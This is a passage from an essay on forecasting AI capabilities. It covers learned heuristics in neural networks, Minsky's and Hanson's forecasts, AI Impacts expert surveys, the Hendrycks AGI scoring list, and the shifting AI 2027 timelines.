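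Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal moves, but when one had to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had learned enough about the board for its original task, and that knowledge was still useful for others. After a little further training, a transformer already trained on Othello identified which colour had more pieces 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

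Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the gravity failure to the original researchers' decision to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own token. The network therefore started with no information about which positions were close together, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

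Their network still didn't learn Newton's method when it was given 100 past positions. It represented the size and shape of each planet's ellipse, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton. When they gave it only the last two positions, it represented the force almost exactly. The version with more history predicted orbits more accurately, so training for prediction alone would not have favoured Newton's method. People who already knew the physics had to choose the two-position limit that led to it.

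### What learned tricks mean for a forecast

If networks acquire most of their tricks through training, Minsky could be right that a mind consists of many separate tricks, even if he was wrong about the work needed to build one. Nobody at Meta designed a neuron for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. A network with a million such tricks might take no longer to build than one with a thousand, given enough data and computing power.

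Training also adjusts the tricks to work together, as it did with AlexNet's layers. In Llama 3, the rules simply add to the scores of possible answers.

A forecaster should then ask how often a skill helps predict the training data, which matters much more than how many skills there are. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting capabilities this way. Suppose a network needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill. If the skill helps with one token in ten billion, the network needs about 10 trillion tokens, fewer than the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. If it helps with one in a trillion, the network needs about 67 times as much text as Llama 3 had. Reading the same text again wouldn't help much because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes, repetition adds no new rare skills.

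Developers can get around this by writing the 1,000 examples or building a practice environment, which requires some of the labour Minsky expected. Nobody can yet make such a forecast with much confidence, because it is hard to predict how rare a skill is, what else it depends on, or how many examples it takes.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the quantization model to explain why a network design that can express more kinds of computation improves faster with scale. If a design can't express a skill, more training examples won't teach it, as people who expect networks to be missing parts would predict.

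### When the problems are unfamiliar

Critics reply that heuristics work only on problems like those in training. A model could learn thousands of rules for adding three-digit numbers and still fail on thirty-digit ones. If so, a model trained on broad data can appear to have general ability even though it is limited to the range of that data. Chollet makes a similar argument against measuring intelligence by counting skills.

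The failures in arithmetic and orbital physics support this. So do small experiments that Vafa and colleagues ran on three leading models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, and asked for the other forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though Newton's law presumably appeared many times in all three models' training data. However, the researchers didn't label the numbers as forces in the prompt, so the task required identifying the law as well as applying it.

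Defenders of general learning can answer that a model doesn't need a new trick for every problem if it can combine the ones it has. People add long numbers using a memorised table of one-digit sums and a procedure for carrying. A language model can do the same by writing out its working. It can then add numbers of any length using a table learned from short sums, as long as it makes no mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku could also combine steps without writing them down. To work out $(4+5) \times 3$, it used its features for 4 plus 5 to get an intermediate result instead of a final answer.

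How general a model's procedures are depends on whether it uses the same parts when a problem looks different. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that overlap between a model's circuits predicts whether its ability in one format carries over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well on planning problems with random names as on those with normal names, which suggests that the best recent models can reuse many of the same parts.

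But those results don't show how the model works internally. The detailed circuit studies used Claude 3.5 Haiku and smaller open models, and a much stronger model such as GPT-6 Astra may work differently. A forecaster can be fairly confident that wider training will keep adding capabilities where examples are plentiful or easy to make. Original research is harder to forecast because it may depend on finding a rule, like Newton's, that a model doesn't need in order to predict familiar cases better.

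## Forecasts made by counting capabilities

Minsky made one of the earliest forecasts of this kind in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. He pointed out that machines had begun to play games, learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems and deal with ordinary language.

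By the mid-1990s, about a generation later, programs could do something in most of these compartments but had mastered very few. Minsky seems to have considered a compartment nearly finished once a program could do something in it. That assumption was right for calculus but wrong for conversation, which took another quarter of a century.

Some early optimism came from ideas about chess rather than from counting capabilities. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, cites a history of the field in which some of Minsky's contemporaries believed that anyone who found the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the computer that succeeded could only play chess.

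### "Three to eight years"

A much bolder forecast has been attributed to Minsky since November 1970, when Life magazine published Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, the Stanford robot. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

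Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Muehlhauser notes that Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought the timetable wishful and asked for 15 years, but that claim relies on his reporting too.

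In the 1997 interview, Minsky said he had really agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who thought hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Minsky may have misremembered, since the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981. But he gave Bernstein the figures of four and four hundred years at about that time, so he may have been adapting McCarthy's joke rather than calculating the figures from a hundred mechanisms.

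A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. No such machine existed by 2022, so the last group was right.

### Hanson's survey of subfields

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI, asked specialists about the part of the field they knew best. At a conference in 2012 he asked a few people with twenty years' experience how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in that time. They said about 5 to 10 per cent, and they had not noticed any acceleration. He went on asking researchers he met, about a dozen by the time of his book *The Age of Em* (2016), and most gave similar answers. If the pace stays the same, the whole distance takes:

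$$\frac{20}{0.10}=200 \text{ years} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{20}{0.05}=400 \text{ years}$$

At that pace, progress from 2012 to 2026 should have been between 3.5 and 7 percentage points. Object recognition, planning and answering questions in ordinary language have all advanced much further.

Hanson's respondents may have described the past accurately. But AlexNet also appeared in 2012, and over the next decade researchers in one subfield after another replaced their own methods with the same training procedure. A specialist looking back over twenty years of hand-built vision or translation programs was measuring progress made with methods that the field would soon abandon.

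The extrapolation also depends on what "5 per cent of the way" means. Suppose ability in a subfield doubles every four years. It could rise from 0.16 to 5 per cent of the human level in 20 years, which a specialist would call slow, and then reach the human level in about another 17.

### Many small tools or a few insights

Hanson based his expectation of slow progress on a theory he had defended from 2008 onwards against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, in blog posts and then in a live debate in 2011. They mainly disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind.

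Hanson thought that most useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which a large community accumulates over time, and that big insights are rare. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and that with the right design a mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Neither offered a date for human-level AI, and Yudkowsky wrote that neither of them knew which decade it would arrive in.

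Supporters of each man have since claimed that events proved him right. Yudkowsky was clearly right to doubt Cyc, a project in which people enter facts into a database by hand. Hanson had found it promising, but today's leading systems don't use it. Hanson was right that breakthroughs come when hardware is cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. He also expected designs to converge, so that an improvement in one system would soon help others. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay mostly where they were made, but the spread of the transformer contradicts this.

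Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagree about how much a machine needs to learn from people. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of human skill mattered little. Hanson replied that it was weak evidence, because his theory had always allowed for narrow tools to advance quickly. Large language models then turned out to need an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better.

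GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, started another argument. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Hanson had expected systems to need separate training for each domain. He recalled arguing in the original debate that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can still design cars. That remark is hard to find in the roughly 700-page published text, but Yudkowsky did argue there that a machine as good as people at biology research could also learn many other jobs.

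The number of insights is the most important prediction for a forecaster and the hardest to score. The source code of a large language model is fairly short and its design is simple, which suggests that it took only a few insights. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. The count for the same system can therefore be two or two hundred, depending on whether it covers the design or the work of getting it to run well.

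### Every task and every occupation

In four surveys since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. One is high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is the point when machines could take over every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 per cent chance of each.

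| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. About 10 per cent of the people it invited replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts invited people who had published at major academic venues, where those companies now publish less.

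An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is more than half a century later. In the newsletter post *AI Impacts Survey*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the weirdest part of the exercise and notes that the people who ran the survey were confused by it too.

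*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the difference by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. This explanation doesn't fit the survey question, which was when occupations would become fully automatable, not when machines would replace all workers. AI Impacts uses the phrase "think feasibility, not adoption" in its instructions.

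The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before respondents give a date for all occupations, they estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated, so they already have a particular hard case in mind. Someone who sees only the words "every task" may instead picture one very capable machine. If this is right, the question about occupations leads people to reason like Minsky, and the question about tasks leads them to reason like Sutton.

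AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions from the 2023 survey, which gives a 20 per cent chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. This range reflects the uncertainty more honestly than a single median would, but it is wide partly because of how the questions were worded.

The choice of question also affects the dates far more than recent progress does. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date by 56 years without any new evidence. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast for when AI could do every task moved by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions have stayed nearly identical, so most of those 19 years probably reflect a real change of opinion.

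### Ten abilities with equal weights

In the surveys, each respondent has to imagine the list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty colleagues, gives a list that anyone can check. By its definition, an AI counts as AGI if it can handle as wide a range of mental tasks as an adult with a good education, and do them at least as well.

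Hendrycks and colleagues took their categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built through factor analysis. They chose ten abilities, gave each 10 per cent of the total score, and tested two models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
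| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so at the same pace a model would reach 100 in early 2029. But 10 of those 30 points came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has the maximum score. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are for storing memories, retrieving them and speed, where GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4, so the projection holds only if models start to improve in these abilities.

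In an article published with the paper, Adam Khoja, one of its authors, and Laura Hiscott made a forecast by looking at each gap separately. They argued that ordinary research and engineering would close most of the gaps, and that continual learning was the most likely to need a breakthrough. They estimated a 50 per cent chance of a score of 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

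Many readers objected to weighting the ten abilities equally. Speed arguably shouldn't count as much as reasoning, and an employer would value the abilities differently for an accountant and a translator. But changing the weights doesn't alter the result much. GPT-5 would score about 51 if storing memories counted double, and about 63 if it didn't count at all.

How the scores combine is a more serious problem. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and they warn that a system with a total score of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia. If they are right, GPT-5's score of zero in one area matters more than its total of 57.

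The list may not suit machines, because it comes from factor analysis of human test scores and so may leave out abilities that nearly everyone has. The authors also treat some substitutes, such as a very long context window used in place of long-term memory, as workarounds that hide a weakness. A forecaster who cares only whether a system can do the work would give credit for a substitute that was good enough.

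### Counts without an agreed list

A percentage is much harder to interpret when the list behind it is someone's private judgement. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, cites an early 2025 estimate that AI had achieved 88 per cent of the capabilities needed for AGI. Later that year, GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on Hendrycks's list. The two figures count different things, so the lower one does not mean that AI had got worse. Nobody can reconcile them without agreeing on which capabilities belong on the list.

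Roitblat says such estimates have "little justification". One reason is that a test score doesn't show how a system got its answers. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining squares. A program could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one light and one dark square, and that the missing corners were the same colour. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second helps with larger boards and other tiling puzzles.

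Roitblat also argues that people still do most of the work in AI, and lists 17 things they contribute, including the training data, the number of layers and the prompt. He lists one contribution from the machine, adjusting the parameters. This comparison has the same fault as the 88 per cent figure, since adjusting billions of parameters is a single item only because he chose not to divide it.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a list made for another purpose. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) selected more than 6,000 text-based tasks that a language model could attempt from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work. Experienced workers made over 60,000 judgements of the results. Models succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that take a person around an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and at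 more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025.

Researchers tested whether AI masters small groups of tasks abruptly or improves at most tasks gradually. They found little evidence of abrupt gains. If the trend continues, they expect that by 2030 models will complete most text-based tasks to a barely sufficient standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time.

This is probably the best count of its kind, and it is evidence against predicting a separate arrival date for each capability, since AI has been improving at thousands of tasks together. It can't give a date for AGI, because it includes only tasks that suit a language model, and a job may also depend on the tasks it leaves out.

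### Benchmarks and gaps

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known recent scenario for the arrival of very powerful AI. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had seen no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. *AI 2027* supported its story with forecasts of when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

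One forecasting method, "benchmarks and gaps", turned a list of missing capabilities into a date:

1. Estimate when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR.
2. List what would still separate that AI from a superhuman coder. The gaps included longer projects, bigger and more complicated codebases, work without ready-made feedback, several projects at once, specialised knowledge, and cost and speed.
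3. Estimate how long each gap will take to cross, add the times together, and include something for gaps nobody has thought of.
4. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up the research.

The list is explicit, which makes the forecast easy to criticise. Its weakness is that almost every duration was a personal estimate, since no one had crossed these gaps before. In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal reviewed the code for the project's timeline forecasts and argued that they depended much more on assumptions about acceleration than on data.

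The title also made the forecast sound more definite than it was. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year. His median for the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved to 2028. Other team members' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s.

The authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the original model and put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original did, largely because it includes a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point.

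By August 2026 the team was mainly forecasting an "automated coder", good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates were that uplift was currently 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

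$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

This method gives May 2028. After combining it with other methods, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that it would come after October 2070. They also judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*.

Three months later they changed their minds, after METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its AI progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that means 0.8 of a doubling, AI alone made progress $2^{0.8}$, or roughly 1.7, times as fast. Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the team's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

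*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. The update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and estimates that AI's contribution to the pace of development was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

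This forecast depends heavily on one estimate about one company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz welcomes the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

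Between April 2025 and November 2026 the authors moved their dates later and then earlier by years, each time mainly because of a new estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development. The list of gaps had little effect on these changes.

### What the forecasters disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts gives much later dates. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date, assuming AGI arrives by then, was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events in general, gave 2047.

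The list explains little of the gap between the 2050 and 2027 forecasts. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a demanding standard, but so is automating all white-collar work, and Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that this will happen before 2028. The two groups are forecasting similar capabilities and disagree about how soon AI will reach them.

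*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study that measured this disagreement directly. Respondents estimated the chance that progress in the next few years would fit six years of advances into two, a threefold speedup. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. METR's later estimate of 1.3 to 3 times reaches that speed only at its upper end, and covers one company over a much shorter period. Both surveys came before METR's report, so some respondents might now give earlier dates.

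The rate is also uncertain because people measure it differently. METR's estimate depends partly on an index of benchmark scores. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark automatically. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

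Other disagreements do come from the list, including the one between Hanson, who counts thousands of insights, and Yudkowsky, who counts ten. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed, while 52.4 per cent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. They had all read the same definition, which required AGI to perform at the level of a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but different views about the rate of progress can hardly explain so large a split among people who have access to the same systems. They must disagree about which abilities count or whether today's systems have them.

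Some apparent disagreements come from the wording of questions or results rather than from the list or the rate. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the 56-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is mostly due to how the questions were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what share of their panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The result, 23 per cent, was worded so that it seemed to be the chance of rapid progress by 2030, but that chance might be much lower or higher. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute corrected the wording after titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*'s code, helped to point out the error.
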